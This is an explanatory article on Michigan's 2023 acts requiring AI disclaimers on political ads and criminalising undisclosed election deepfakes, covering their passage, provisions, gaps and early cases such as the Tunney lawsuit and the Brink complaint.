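# Michigan's 2023 laws on AI-generated political ads and election deepfakes

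## How Michigan came to pass the four acts

Michigan regulates artificial intelligence (AI) in election campaigns through four acts. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed them on 30 November 2023, and they took effect on 13 February 2024. Two of them contain the main rules. The ad disclaimer law (section 59 of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act) requires a paid political ad made wholly or substantially with AI to carry a written or spoken disclaimer saying so. The deepfake statute (section 932f of the Michigan Election Law) makes it a crime to distribute certain undisclosed deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. The other two acts define AI and set sentencing guidelines for repeat offenders.

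A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. In late 2023, on the eve of the signing, The 'Gander, a Michigan news site, reported that generative AI tools could produce convincing images, video and audio in seconds, and that national campaigns had begun to experiment with them. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad made entirely with AI, which showed boarded-up shops and military patrols in an imagined second Biden term and disclosed in small print that AI had been used. In July Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis for president, cloned Donald Trump's voice to read out a social media post that Trump had written but never spoken. *Campaigns; Artificial Intelligence* (Schneider, 2023), an analysis for the Michigan Senate, cited a third case, in which the DeSantis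 campaign allegedly used AI-generated pictures of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci without disclosing that they were AI-generated.

None of these came from a Michigan race, and lawmakers in Lansing mostly feared what was still to come. The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023), a nonpartisan staff analysis, described AI content as "becoming indistinguishable from real-life media to an unsuspecting eye" and reported concern that deceptive fakes would spread through campaigns unless the state required disclosure. Michigan also had a lot at stake in 2024. Michigan Public noted that the state was a presidential battleground with an open US Senate seat, two open congressional seats and a closely divided state House.

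Congress had discussed political deepfakes but passed no law on them. A Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would have banned materially deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, to regulate deepfakes under its existing rules against "fraudulent misrepresentation". The commission opened the petition to public comment in August 2023 but had not ruled on it by the time the Michigan bills reached Whitmer. Google and Meta had meanwhile announced that they would require political advertisers on their platforms to disclose AI content.

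Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's secretary of state and chief election official, pressed for both federal and state legislation. According to The 'Gander, she flew to Washington in early November 2023 to urge senators to pass the Klobuchar–Hawley bill and encouraged them to lobby their own state legislators for similar laws. She also asked for federal money so that states could teach voters to spot deepfakes and hire someone to handle AI. Her department testified in Lansing for the Michigan bills.

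### The bills in the Legislature

The package began on 12 October 2023 as five House bills. Penelope Tsernoglou, an East Lansing Democrat who chaired the House Elections Committee, sponsored the two main ones, House Bills 5141 (ad disclaimers) and 5144 (deepfakes). Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar, sponsored 5143, which defined AI. Two more Democrats, Ranjeev Puri of Canton and Noah Arbit of West Bloomfield, sponsored the sentencing bills, 5142 and 5145.

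Tsernoglou presented the package as a matter of public trust. "There's a lot of mistrust in government these days," she said in a statement from the Michigan House Democrats (2023), adding that the state had a duty to stand against deceiving voters. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Curbs AI Election Deepfakes Ahead of Key 2024 Races* (2023), she said she hoped the laws would "promote positive campaigning". According to a paraphrase in BABL AI's *Michigan Enacts Legislation Regulating AI in Political Campaigns*, Bierlein pointed to AI's growing effect on elections and the need for transparency as the technology changed, and welcomed bipartisan work.

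The House Elections Committee heard testimony on 17 October and advanced the bills the same day, five days after their introduction. Public Citizen and Voters Not Politicians, a Michigan voting-rights group, joined the Department of State in support. Supporters argued that disclaimers would inform voters without restricting free speech. Pure Integrity for Michigan Elections registered opposition, but the House Fiscal Agency's summary of the testimony includes no argument against the bills and no challenge to the supporters' claim about disclaimers. It lists only concerns about the right penalties and remedies and about how to target bad actors without affecting others.

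The text that the House passed two weeks later was narrower in several places. The committee's ad bill covered material "partially or wholly" generated by AI, according to the House Fiscal Agency's analysis of 25 October. The House changed this to "wholly or substantially", which excludes ads with a trivial AI element. The committee's deepfake bill would have covered a distributor who recklessly disregarded whether a clip was false, but the House version of the crime required knowledge that it was. The House also broadened who could sue, adding organisations that represent deceived voters. On the floor, Bierlein and Jay DeBoyer, another Republican, each won an amendment striking one item from the main bills. The agency's before-and-after descriptions suggest that the item was an option to bring any lawsuit in Ingham County, home of the state capital.

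The House passed all five bills on 1 November. The table combines the roll calls in the *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2023) with the later votes from MichiganVotes, a site that tracks the Legislature.

| Bill | Sponsor | House, 1 Nov | Senate, 9 Nov | House vote on Senate changes, 9 Nov | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5141 | Tsernoglou | 59–51 | 20–16 | 60–46 | Public Act 263 |
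| 5142 | Puri | 59–51 | none | none | Died in Senate committee |
| 5143 | Bierlein | 63–47 | 20–16 | 61–45 | Public Act 264 |
| 5144 | Tsernoglou | 60–50 | 20–16 | 61–45 | Public Act 265 |
| 5145 | Arbit | 58–52 | 20–16 | 58–48 | Public Act 266 |

The House votes fell largely along party lines, although supporters called the package bipartisan and it had a Republican sponsor and Republican co-sponsors. Democrats held 56 of the 110 seats, and on 1 November the bills drew between two Republican votes (on 5145) and seven (on the definition bill). Only Bierlein and Brian BeGole voted for all five. Joseph Aragona, a Republican co-sponsor, voted against every bill and had his name removed from each. DeBoyer also voted no, even on the bill he had just amended. Their reasons are hard to establish. Several Republicans explained their votes against gun bills in that day's journal, but no one did so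 for the AI bills.

The Senate changed the ad bill more than the House had. Under the House version, as described in the Senate Fiscal Agency's *Campaigns; Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a first undisclosed AI ad would have been a misdemeanor with up to 93 days in jail, and a third a felony with up to two years in prison. The Senate replaced these criminal penalties with civil fines. It also dropped a separate disclaimer requirement for AI communications that were not qualified political advertisements, and the right of candidates and the attorney general to seek court orders against offending ads. But it widened the bill in one respect, extending it from ads made by or on behalf of a candidate or committee to any paid ad about a candidate, election or ballot question that contains the relevant AI material. A floor amendment then exempted businesses regulated by the Michigan Public Service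 Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, and their affiliates.

The Senate made two changes to the deepfake bill, according to MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023). One requires anyone who relies on a disclaimer for an edited clip to cite the source of the unedited original. The more important change limited the crime to media produced by AI, whereas the House version had covered fakes made by any technical means other than physical impersonation. The statute therefore does not cover a misleading video that someone edits without AI.

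The switch to civil fines also explains why a fifth bill, Puri's House Bill 5142, did not become law. The bill would have added the felony of repeatedly failing to disclose AI in ads to the state's sentencing guidelines, but the Senate removed that felony, which left the bill without a purpose. BillTrack50's *MI HB5142* (2023) lists its last action as a Senate committee meeting on 8 November 2023 and marks it dead at the end of 2024. Just before the signing, the 'Gander still reported that campaigns faced up to 93 days' imprisonment, a penalty from the earlier version.

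The Legislature passed the four surviving bills in its final session before adjourning for the year (Davidson, 2023, *Poll worker protections, AI rules for political ads bills passed*). Whitmer signed them on 30 November at the Detroit branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. They were among 23 election bills that also dealt with early voting, voter registration and the harassment of election workers. She said it had become too easy to spread falsehoods digitally. Benson called the AI measures "a significant first step" and expected more to follow.

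The official text of each act confirms that Whitmer signed it on 30 November, but some legislative trackers give other dates. MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5143 / Public Act 264* (2023) gives 1 December, the day the secretary of state's office received the signed act for filing. The headline of Plural Policy's *HB 5145* (2023) gives 31 December, although the log beneath it puts Whitmer's approval at 12:46 pm on 30 November.

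### What each act does

Public Act 263, the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5141* (2023), is the ad disclaimer law. It covers paid ads and also requires a disclaimer on prerecorded campaign phone messages generated wholly or substantially by AI.

Public Act 264, the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5143* (2023), adds a definition of artificial intelligence to the Campaign Finance Act.

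Public Act 265, the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5144* (2023), is the deepfake statute. It creates the crime and allows civil suits to stop a deepfake's distribution.

Public Act 266 (Michigan Legislature, *Enrolled House Bill No. 5145*, 2023) lists a repeat deepfake offence in the sentencing guidelines as a Class E felony with a five-year maximum. It does the same for a third or later offence of intimidating an election official, which comes from a separate bill, House Bill 4129. The guidelines help a judge choose a sentence within the statutory limit and have been advisory since a 2015 Michigan Supreme Court ruling.

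The definition of artificial intelligence in Public Act 264 determines how far both main laws reach. It covers a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The version from the House ended at about that point. The final act also requires the system to use machine and human inputs to perceive real and virtual environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". The wording closely follows the federal definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress wrote to organise research policy.

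Because of that origin, the definition covers far more than generative AI. A system that ranks search results or flags fraudulent payments would also meet it. The definition doesn't mention generating images, sound or video, so an image generator or voice cloner has to qualify under the more general language, as a system whose model predicts what picture or sound fits a request. That reading is reasonable and plainly the one the sponsors intended, but a defendant could still dispute whether such a tool "perceives" an environment. Splicing a recording by hand, slowing it down or hiring an impressionist doesn't involve an AI system under any reading.

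The shared definition is also why the Legislature tied the bills together. It used a clause called a tie-bar, which stops one bill from taking effect unless another becomes law. Bills 5141 and 5143 were tied to each other because the ad law in 5141 uses a term that 5143 defines, and the Campaign Finance Act would have had no use for that definition without 5141. The deepfake bill belongs to a different statute but borrows the definition by cross-reference, so the Senate tied it to 5143 when it limited the crime to AI-made media. Bill 5145 depended on both 5144 and 4129 because it lists felonies that those two bills create. Some ties ran only one way, so the ad disclaimer law could have taken effect without the deepfake statute. All four acts have the same effective date.

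### The fifth state

Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections* placed Michigan after Texas, California, Minnesota and Washington. Benson used the same count at the signing. Texas acted first, in 2019, banning deepfakes in the last 30 days before an election, and California followed that year with a 60-day rule. Minnesota and Washington passed their laws in 2023. The House Fiscal Agency treated California's law as having expired at the start of 2023, so it is safest to read the figure as the number of states that had passed such a law, whether or not it was still in force. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, said the group expected states across the country to follow the example of Michigan's disclosure requirement.

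## What the two main laws require

The ad disclaimer law is meant to provide transparency and applies year-round to paid political ads, whether or not they are deceptive. The deepfake statute targets deception and covers anyone who distributes a deepfake, even if no money changes hands. It applies only near an election, and a prosecutor must prove what the person knew and intended.

### The ad disclaimer law

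Section 59 of the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* applies to any "person, committee, or other entity" that creates, originally publishes or originally distributes a qualified political advertisement. This covers both the group behind an ad and the agency that produces it, but the word "originally" excludes people who only share the ad afterwards. The section doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so a campaign could apparently break the law if a contractor used AI without telling it. In *Michigan Introduces Disclaimer Requirements on Political Ads Using AI*, Elias Law Group advised campaigns to consider covering AI in their contracts with media vendors.

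An ad counts as a qualified political advertisement if it is paid for, relates to a candidate, election or ballot question in Michigan, and contains any image, audio or video generated wholly or substantially with AI. The statute lists many formats, including search engine marketing, video ads, issue ads, mobile app ads and sponsorships. Its wording includes candidates for federal office, although the state has since doubted that it can apply the law to them. The definition does not cover AI-generated text, so a leaflet written entirely by a chatbot needs no disclaimer if it contains no images generated wholly or substantially with AI.

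The law can cover a political ad that misleads no one. An AI-generated sunrise behind a candidate's slogan could be enough to bring an ad under it. Elias Law Group called Michigan the first state to regulate AI in political ads whether or not the AI could deceive the public.

Whether the law covers an ad made partly with AI depends on the word "substantially", which the section does not define. It could refer to the share of a picture that AI produced, or to how much the AI part matters to the message. A photograph that a designer sharpened with an AI tool is probably not covered, since the House replaced "partially" with "substantially". A picture of a real candidate in front of an AI-generated crowd is much harder to classify.

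The required disclaimer can also be false for ads that mix real and AI-generated material. An ad qualifies if it contains *any* image generated wholly or substantially by AI, but the disclaimer must say that the *advertisement* was generated in whole or substantially by AI. A sponsor who adds one generated picture to a minute of real footage must therefore include that statement even though almost all of the ad is real.

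The disclaimer must be clear and conspicuous, and in the same language as the ad. Its form depends on the medium:

- In a graphic, the letters must be at least as large as most of the other text.
- In an audio ad, a voice must read the disclaimer audibly at the beginning or end, for at least three seconds.
- A video with sound needs both forms: at least four seconds of writing on screen, and at least three seconds of speech at the beginning or end.

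Silent videos, which are common on social media, do not clearly fit any of these descriptions. They still need a clear and conspicuous disclaimer, but the section does not specify how long the disclaimer must appear.

Satire and parody are exempt, though the section defines neither. Broadcasters are exempt when a customer pays them to air an ad. They are also exempt when they show AI material in a genuine news programme, if they make clear that it does not accurately represent what the person said or did. Websites, newspapers and magazines that routinely carry news and commentary are not liable if they give advertisers a written policy requiring the disclaimer.

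The broadest exemption covers businesses regulated by the state's Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), along with their affiliates. Read literally, it lets an electric utility run an AI-made ad on a ballot question without a disclaimer. It also seems to make the conditions on news broadcasts pointless, because broadcasters, which the FCC regulates, would be exempt anyway.

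A first violation is a civil infraction with a fine of up to $250. Each later violation carries a fine of up to $1,000. The section treats each offending ad "distributed or aired to the public" as a separate violation, so five different ads are five violations. It is less clear whether one ad that a station airs fifty times counts as one violation or fifty. The fines could become serious for a large campaign if each airing counts, but otherwise they are trivial next to the cost of television time.

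Section 47 of the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* (MCL 169.247) sets a stricter rule for prerecorded phone calls that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question. If AI generated the message wholly or substantially, it must include this sentence: "This message was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence." The call must also identify who paid for it and give contact details. A knowing violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 93 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, whereas running the same undisclosed message as a television ad brings only a civil fine. A recorded call that attacks a candidate without expressly urging a vote appears to fall outside section 47.

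Official guidance has blurred these distinctions. *Protecting Michigan Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, a voter guide from the Michigan Department of Attorney General, describes a single 2023 law requiring campaigns to disclose AI in ads and warns that violations could bring "fines or jail time". An ordinary ad can lead to jail time only if it also breaks another provision, such as the deepfake statute.

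### The deepfake statute

Section 932f of the *Michigan Election Law* bars a person from distributing materially deceptive media, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, if four conditions all hold. The conditions concern knowledge, timing, harm to a candidate and deception of voters.

The distributor must know that the media falsely represents the depicted individual. As introduced, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023) also covered a person who "recklessly disregards whether" it does. Suppose a volunteer receives a damaging clip, suspects it is fake and posts it without checking. The original bill might have made that a crime, but under the act the volunteer is guilty only if a prosecutor can prove actual knowledge. Whoever made the fake will nearly always have that knowledge, but many of the people who spread it will not, so dropping recklessness excludes most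 of them from the statute. The same standard applies in civil suits, where the plaintiff must prove knowledge by clear and convincing evidence.

The distribution must also fall within 90 days before an election, including a primary. Wayne County's *August – November 2026 Election Dates* (2025) lists the 2026 primary on 4 August and the general election on 3 November. Including election day, the two 90-day periods run from 6 May to 4 August and from 5 August to 3 November, so the statute applied continuously for the last six months of the campaign.

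The 90-day periods adjoin because the elections are 91 days apart. The League of Women Voters of Michigan's *Election Calendar* also lists a special primary on 3 February 2026 and a special election on 5 May, both for the 35th state Senate district. These dates follow the same 91-day spacing, so every day from 5 November 2025 to 3 November 2026 was within 90 days of an election somewhere in Michigan.

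The statute refers to "an election" in three of its conditions but doesn't say it must be the same election each time. On a literal reading, a fake of a candidate for governor distributed in January 2026 would satisfy the timing condition because one Senate district was about to vote. The more natural reading ties the 90-day window to the targeted candidate's own election. A court would have good reason to prefer that reading, since otherwise the window would have excluded almost nothing in 2026.

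The distributor must intend to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and the distribution must be reasonably likely to do so. The person depicted need not be the candidate, and could be the candidate's spouse or a supposed witness to wrongdoing. The statute does not cover a fake meant only to defeat a ballot question, or a fake of an election official announcing the wrong polling hours, unless the aim is to hurt a particular candidate.

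The remaining condition is that the distributor intends to change how people vote by deceiving them into believing that the depicted individual really said or did what the media shows. The distribution must again be "reasonably likely to cause that result". If "that result" means the false belief, a convincing fake will usually qualify. If it means a change in voting behaviour, the prosecutor will have a much harder case to prove. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026), Scott Babwah Brennen, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, says that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about a deepfake.

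All this applies only to materially deceptive media, which the statute defines as AI-produced images, audio or video that falsely depict a person's speech or conduct and that a reasonable viewer or listener is likely to believe. The bill as introduced also covered a false "appearance", but the Legislature dropped that word, so the law does not cover pictures that change only how someone looks. Jackson mentions a 2026 video that made a Senate candidate look muscular. A picture that made the same candidate look frail would be just as lawful unless it also showed something the candidate had not done.

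A distributor can avoid the prohibition by including a disclaimer that the media was manipulated by technical means and "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". The statute includes a model sentence but allows other wording. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. An audio recording must include it in spoken form at the beginning and end. An image must carry a readable written disclaimer, also at least as large as most of the other text. The disclaimer must always be in the same language as the media.

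A fake made by editing existing material must also cite the source of the unedited original, so that people can compare the two. This works well for a speech in which AI has replaced a few words. How the rule applies to a cloned voice is less clear. The cloning tool was trained on real recordings but didn't edit them in the usual sense, and its user may not know which recordings were used.

A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A violation within five years of a previous conviction is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Repeated violations before a first conviction are still misdemeanours.

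### Where the laws differ and overlap

| | Ad disclaimer law | Deepfake statute |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution covered | Paid ads | Paid or unpaid |
| Period | All year | 90 days before an election |
| Ballot questions | Covered | Not covered unless a candidate is the target |
| Must the content be deceptive? | No | Yes |
| Knowledge or intent | Not mentioned | Both required |
| Satire and parody | Exempt | No express exemption |
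| Disclaimer on a video with sound | Written for 4 seconds and spoken for 3 | Written throughout |
| Penalty | Fine up to $250, then $1,000 | Up to 90 days or $500, or both; felony on repeat |

A paid video that shows a believable fake of a candidate in the 90-day window can need both disclaimers. They differ in wording as well as timing, since one concerns how the ad was made and the other whether the events in it happened. A sponsor can combine them. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, described a June 2026 ad from Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, in which an AI version of Attorney General Dana Nessel recited both at the end. Speech at the end of a video does not satisfy the deepfake statute, which requires written text that is visible throughout. The ad, which showed Nesbitt driving a tractor towards a fallen Governor Whitmer, may not have needed either disclaimer if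 it counted as satire.

The ad disclaimer law exempts satire and parody, but the deepfake statute does not. That statute covers satire only if a reasonable viewer would take it for real and its author intended to deceive. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Bridge Michigan that a political deepfake that is satire or parody "will not be regulated by law", but she was referring to the constitutional protection of satire.

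*FAKE Video Shows Abdul El-Sayed, Ms. Rachel Talking To Kids* (Payne, 2026), a Lead Stories fact check, examined an AI video of El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, and the children's entertainer Ms. Rachel telling children about Israeli "colonizers". The account that posted it on 13 August 2026, inside the window, described itself as an AI media platform and "Mostly satire, always entertaining". That description would help the account argue that it did not mean to deceive, but it would not count as a disclaimer. The statute requires a disclaimer in the media itself, and people can see the video without seeing the account's profile.

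The deepfake statute also lacks the ad law's exemptions for broadcasters and platforms. News broadcasters can still show a deepfake to debunk it, because they do not intend to deceive anyone.

### Five examples

The following are readings of the text, not court rulings.

A paid ad might surround real quotations from an opponent with AI-generated scenery. If the scenery makes up a whole image in the ad, the ad disclaimer law requires a disclaimer, even though every quotation is accurate. If the scenery is only a background behind real footage, the requirement depends on whether the result counts as "substantially" AI-generated. The deepfake statute does not apply as long as the quotations appear as text or in genuine recordings. It is harder to judge whether the statute applies when an AI voice reads them aloud. Never Back Down's 2023 ad raised the same problem by using a cloned Trump voice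 for words he had written but never spoken. The statute leaves unclear whether that makes the depicted "speech" false.

An unpaid fake recording of a candidate, posted 60 days before an election (4 September for the 2026 general election), is the clearest case for the deepfake statute. The ad disclaimer law does not apply because nobody paid for an ad. If the person who posted the recording knew it was an AI fake and wanted voters to believe it and turn against the candidate, the case probably meets all the deepfake statute's conditions.

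The facts about real recordings are rarely so clear. NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* (2026) describes a clip in which a voice identified as that of Jeremy Moss, the Democratic nominee for the 11th Congressional District, says the whole purpose of his campaign is to keep American support for Israel. A primary opponent, Aisha Farooqi, reposted the clip on 21 July, and an advocacy group shared it on 7 August in a post that drew more than 1.5 million views. Both dates fall inside the window. Moss said someone had either stitched the clip together or invented it completely. Farooqi insisted that the voice was his and that an audio analysis would confirm it.

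NOTUS could not establish where the clip came from. There is no offence if it is genuine or if someone spliced it by hand without AI. If it is an AI fake, a person who shared it believing it was real has still committed no crime. Under the original recklessness standard, a prosecutor could have asked whether people sharing an unsourced recording had ignored signs that it was false.

Anthony Hudson was one of three Republicans in the primary for Michigan's 8th Congressional District. In June 2024, his campaign's TikTok account posted a video with AI-generated audio of Martin Luther King Jr. saying he had returned from the dead with "another dream", in which Hudson won the seat, according to Heartland Signal's *Michigan congressional candidate retracts apology for AI audio of MLK Jr* (2024). The video ended with Hudson's voice approving the message. Hudson deleted it and apologised, blaming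 a friend of a volunteer. He reversed himself the same day, saying he would keep the "campaign staffer" and give him a raise.

The primary was on 6 August, so the video fell inside the window. But no reasonable listener would believe that King had come back to endorse a congressional candidate, so King's part of the audio is almost certainly outside the statute. Lansing City Pulse (2024) reported, however, that Hudson first said the person who posted the video had used AI to imitate his voice too. A listener could easily believe that a candidate had approved a message on his own account, so if that first statement was true, Hudson himself was a depicted individual.

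A prosecutor would still have to prove an intent to harm a candidate. The video was supposed to help Hudson, and the statute doesn't say whether helping one candidate in a three-way race counts as harming the other two. The ad disclaimer law probably did not apply either. It covers only a "paid advertisement", which most naturally means paid placement, and neither news report says that anyone paid to promote the video. If someone had, Hudson could have claimed the exemption for parody, though his remark that King would have endorsed him makes it harder to see the video as parody.

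Kevin Kijewski, a Republican candidate for attorney general, posted an AI video in late 2025 that showed El-Sayed setting a chair on fire. Kijewski titled it "Lighting Fires and Walking Away", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *US senate candidate El-Sayed touches on AI deepfake spreading online*. He was responding to El-Sayed, who had condemned the violence against the conservative activist Charlie Kirk but said Kirk's speech was often hateful and inflammatory. The video appears to fall outside the ad disclaimer law because it was a social media post with no reported payment behind it.

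A man lighting a chair is plausible, unlike King's resurrection, and a viewer who missed the title might believe it. El-Sayed said he hoped that Kijewski was "kidding around" but warned that many people can't tell what is real. The title suggests a metaphor about his remarks on Kirk, which would count against an intent to deceive. Timing is the bigger obstacle, because El-Sayed's primary was not until August 2026 and its 90-day window did not open until 6 May. The video would fall within the 90 days only under the literal reading, in which any election in Michigan counts.

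## How the laws have been enforced and what effect they have had

Michigan's officials and courts have had few occasions to apply these laws. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*, reported on 13 July 2026 that AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint since the laws took effect. Jackson, also reporting before the general election, found only one use of the state's AI election law, a lawsuit by a state Senate candidate over a false portrayal. The two reports are consistent because the complaint concerned the ad disclaimer law and the lawsuit concerned a deepfake.

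### Complaints, prosecutions and lawsuits

Anyone who thinks a political ad lacks its AI disclaimer can file a campaign finance complaint with the Bureau of Elections, part of the Department of State, even if they have no personal stake in the race. Department spokesperson Sam May told Bridge Michigan that the bureau investigates every complaint "in accordance with its interpretation of the law". The department's reading of the ad disclaimer law therefore matters a great deal, at least until a court rules on it.

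Breaking the deepfake statute is a crime, so police and prosecutors enforce it. Prosecutors can bring charges after the election, but they must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, including that AI produced the media and that the defendant knew it was false.

Under the text published by the Michigan Legislature, the deepfake statute also allows civil suits by the attorney general, the depicted individual, a candidate whom the fake has injured or is likely to injure, and any organisation that represents voters likely to be deceived. An ordinary voter cannot sue. The plaintiff can file in a county where a party to the alleged violation lives, or in one where the fake could mislead voters in an upcoming election, so a suit over a fake about a candidate for governor could be filed in practically any county.

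A judge must check each complaint for frivolousness as soon as it arrives. If it looks frivolous, the judge suspends the defendant's duty to respond and orders the plaintiff to show why the case should continue. A plaintiff who fails to do so loses the case and may have to pay the defendant's costs and legal fees. The judge can also penalise the plaintiff's lawyer. This gives some protection to defendants such as a comedian whom a candidate sues mainly to run up the comedian's legal bills.

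If the case goes ahead, the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media was false. This standard is much higher than the one in most civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not, but lower than the one for a criminal conviction. A successful plaintiff can get a permanent injunction, and a private plaintiff may also recover costs and legal fees. The statute does not mention damages.

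The deepfake statute also forbids plaintiffs, including the attorney general, to seek a preliminary injunction. A plaintiff facing urgent harm can ordinarily ask a judge for this kind of temporary order within days, before proving the case. A candidate suing under the statute has to win the case before getting an injunction.

Suppose a fake recording of a candidate for governor had appeared on 14 October 2026, and the candidate had sued and served the person responsible that same day. Michigan's court rules normally give a defendant served in person in the state 21 days to answer a complaint, so the answer would have been due on 4 November, the day after the election. The statute doesn't stop a judge from speeding up the case, but the candidate would still have had less than three weeks to gather strong evidence of what the defendant knew. If the recording had been posted anonymously, identifying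 the person responsible could have taken most of that time.

An injunction is much less useful after the vote, because once the 90-day window has closed, there may be nothing unlawful left to stop until the next one opens. An order issued that late mostly helps a candidate who wins a primary and faces the same fake again in the general election. Even then, it binds only the person who broke the law. A social media company that hosts the clip without knowing it is false has not violated the statute, so a plaintiff cannot use this kind of suit to make the company take it down.

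### The fake videos of Jason Tunney

The lawsuit arose from the special election in the 35th state Senate district, which covers parts of Bay, Midland and Saginaw counties. Jason Tunney, a Saginaw attorney, was one of four Republicans in the primary on 3 February 2026. In December 2025, Michigan News Source reported that a website and a Facebook page had carried AI-generated videos portraying him as gay and as the favourite of a transgender advocacy group whose name was a pun on his own. In one, he appeared to kiss another man. Tunney, a conservative, is married to a woman and isn't gay. The videos carried no disclaimer, and the website and page had disappeared by the time of the report.

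Tunney said the State Police were investigating. The attorney general's press secretary said the office had no open investigation. Tunney blamed "an opponent" for the videos, but all three of his rivals denied involvement. One of them, Chadwick Twillman, had initially responded to the Detroit Free Press by defending people's freedom of speech.

The case seems close to what the Legislature intended to cover. The videos showed a candidate doing something he had not done, circulated less than 90 days before his primary, and were probably meant to turn conservative voters against him. A defendant could still point to the group's joke name and argue that the videos were obvious mockery, but Michigan News Source reported that they had confused voters.

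Tunney won the nomination despite the videos, with more than half of the Republican vote in the unofficial results reported in Michigan Public's *Table set for high stakes Michigan Senate special election* (2026). He then lost the special election on 5 May to the Democrat Chedrick Greene, according to Michigan Public's *Greene wins state Senate election in Mid-Michigan, Democrats keep majority* (2026). It is impossible to tell from the result whether the videos contributed to his defeat.

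Tunney sued for $150,000 in damages. MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit* describes the defendant as "a controversial right-wing personality" and the alleged harm as damage to Tunney's reputation. The deepfake statute does not provide for damages, so the claim needs another legal basis, probably defamation. A plaintiff can combine a defamation claim with a request for an injunction under the statute.

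The demand for money makes sense because an order to stop distributing the videos would have achieved little. Tunney's race was over when MLive reported the suit, and the original website and page had been gone for months. Defamation law also covers some people whom the deepfake statute leaves out. A candidate suing for defamation can win by proving that the defendant recklessly disregarded the truth, a standard the Legislature removed from the deepfake bill.

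### The Brink complaint

The campaign finance complaint arose in the Democratic primary in Michigan's 7th Congressional District. Bridget Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine, was running against Matt Maasdam, a former Navy SEAL, and William Lawrence, a political organiser. In June 2026 a new super PAC called Michigan Values PAC spent $365,000 on cable ads in the Lansing, Detroit and Flint areas, according to Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026). Its ad called Brink "Donald Trump's handpicked ambassador" and used real footage from her 2019 Senate confirmation hearing for an earlier post in Slovakia.

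The dispute was over a shot of Trump with a folder that had Brink's picture on it. A Lansing resident, whom Brink's campaign identified as a supporter, complained to the Bureau of Elections that the PAC had used AI to make the shot without saying so. Brink called the ad a deepfake and blamed Maasdam and his "dark money allies". Her campaign noted that the PAC had used the same ad buyer as Vote Vets, a veterans' group spending $750,000 to support Maasdam. His spokesperson responded by citing his pledge to reject corporate PAC money.

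Michigan Advance ran the ad through two AI-detection tools. One rated it as likely human-made, and the other found no strong signs of AI. The PAC later denied using AI, Bridge Michigan reported. An editor could have used ordinary video software to put Brink's picture on the folder, in which case the shot would be just as false but neither law would cover it.

The results from the detection tools support the PAC but don't clear it, because a tool that assesses a whole video can easily miss a few seconds of generated material among real footage. Even after a finding that AI had made the folder shot, the bureau would still have had to decide whether AI had generated that image "wholly or substantially".

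### Proving that a recording is fake

Jeremy Moss's dispute over the clip of his voice shows how much harder this is with audio. Everyone could at least agree which shot in the Brink ad was in question and who had paid for the ad. The earliest posting of the Moss clip that NOTUS reported was on Reddit, where Track AIPAC, a group that documents donations from the pro-Israel lobby, shared it on 24 November 2025.

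The audio analysis that Moss's opponent Aisha Farooqi proposed probably wouldn't establish whether the recording was real. A match would be weak evidence, because a good voice clone is supposed to match the speaker's voice and speech patterns. A recording spliced together from things Moss had said would match too. Finding the original file, or someone who was in the room, would help far more.

Moss won his primary by more than 26,000 votes, but the clip continued to do damage. The online commentator Hasan Piker used it in a broadcast to argue that American Jews' support for Israel exposed them to violence, and politicians from both parties condemned Piker. If the clip is fake, Moss was seriously harmed, and the deepfake statute offers him little help until someone finds its maker. If it is real, he has falsely dismissed his own words as a fabrication. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, which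 helped write Michigan's law, told Jackson she worries that people caught doing wrong will use AI as an excuse in this way.

### Whether federal candidates are covered

The Brink complaint also raised the question of whether the ad disclaimer law applies to congressional races. The law mentions federal office, and Bridge Michigan reported that legislators intended it to cover federal campaigns, but the Department of State says it isn't applying the law to federal candidates. May said this is because the AI rule is part of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, whose general definition of "candidate" excludes people running for federal office.

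The department's reading gives the word "federal" in the AI rule little or no effect. Courts usually try to avoid interpreting a statute that way, and they often let a specific provision prevail over a general definition. According to Elias Law Group's summary, the rule also covers ads relating to a federal *election*, so excluding federal candidates from one definition may not exclude every ad about their races. The department seemed to leave that possibility open, because in July it was still reviewing whether the law might apply to other groups' spending on federal races, which would include spending by a super PAC such as Michigan Values.

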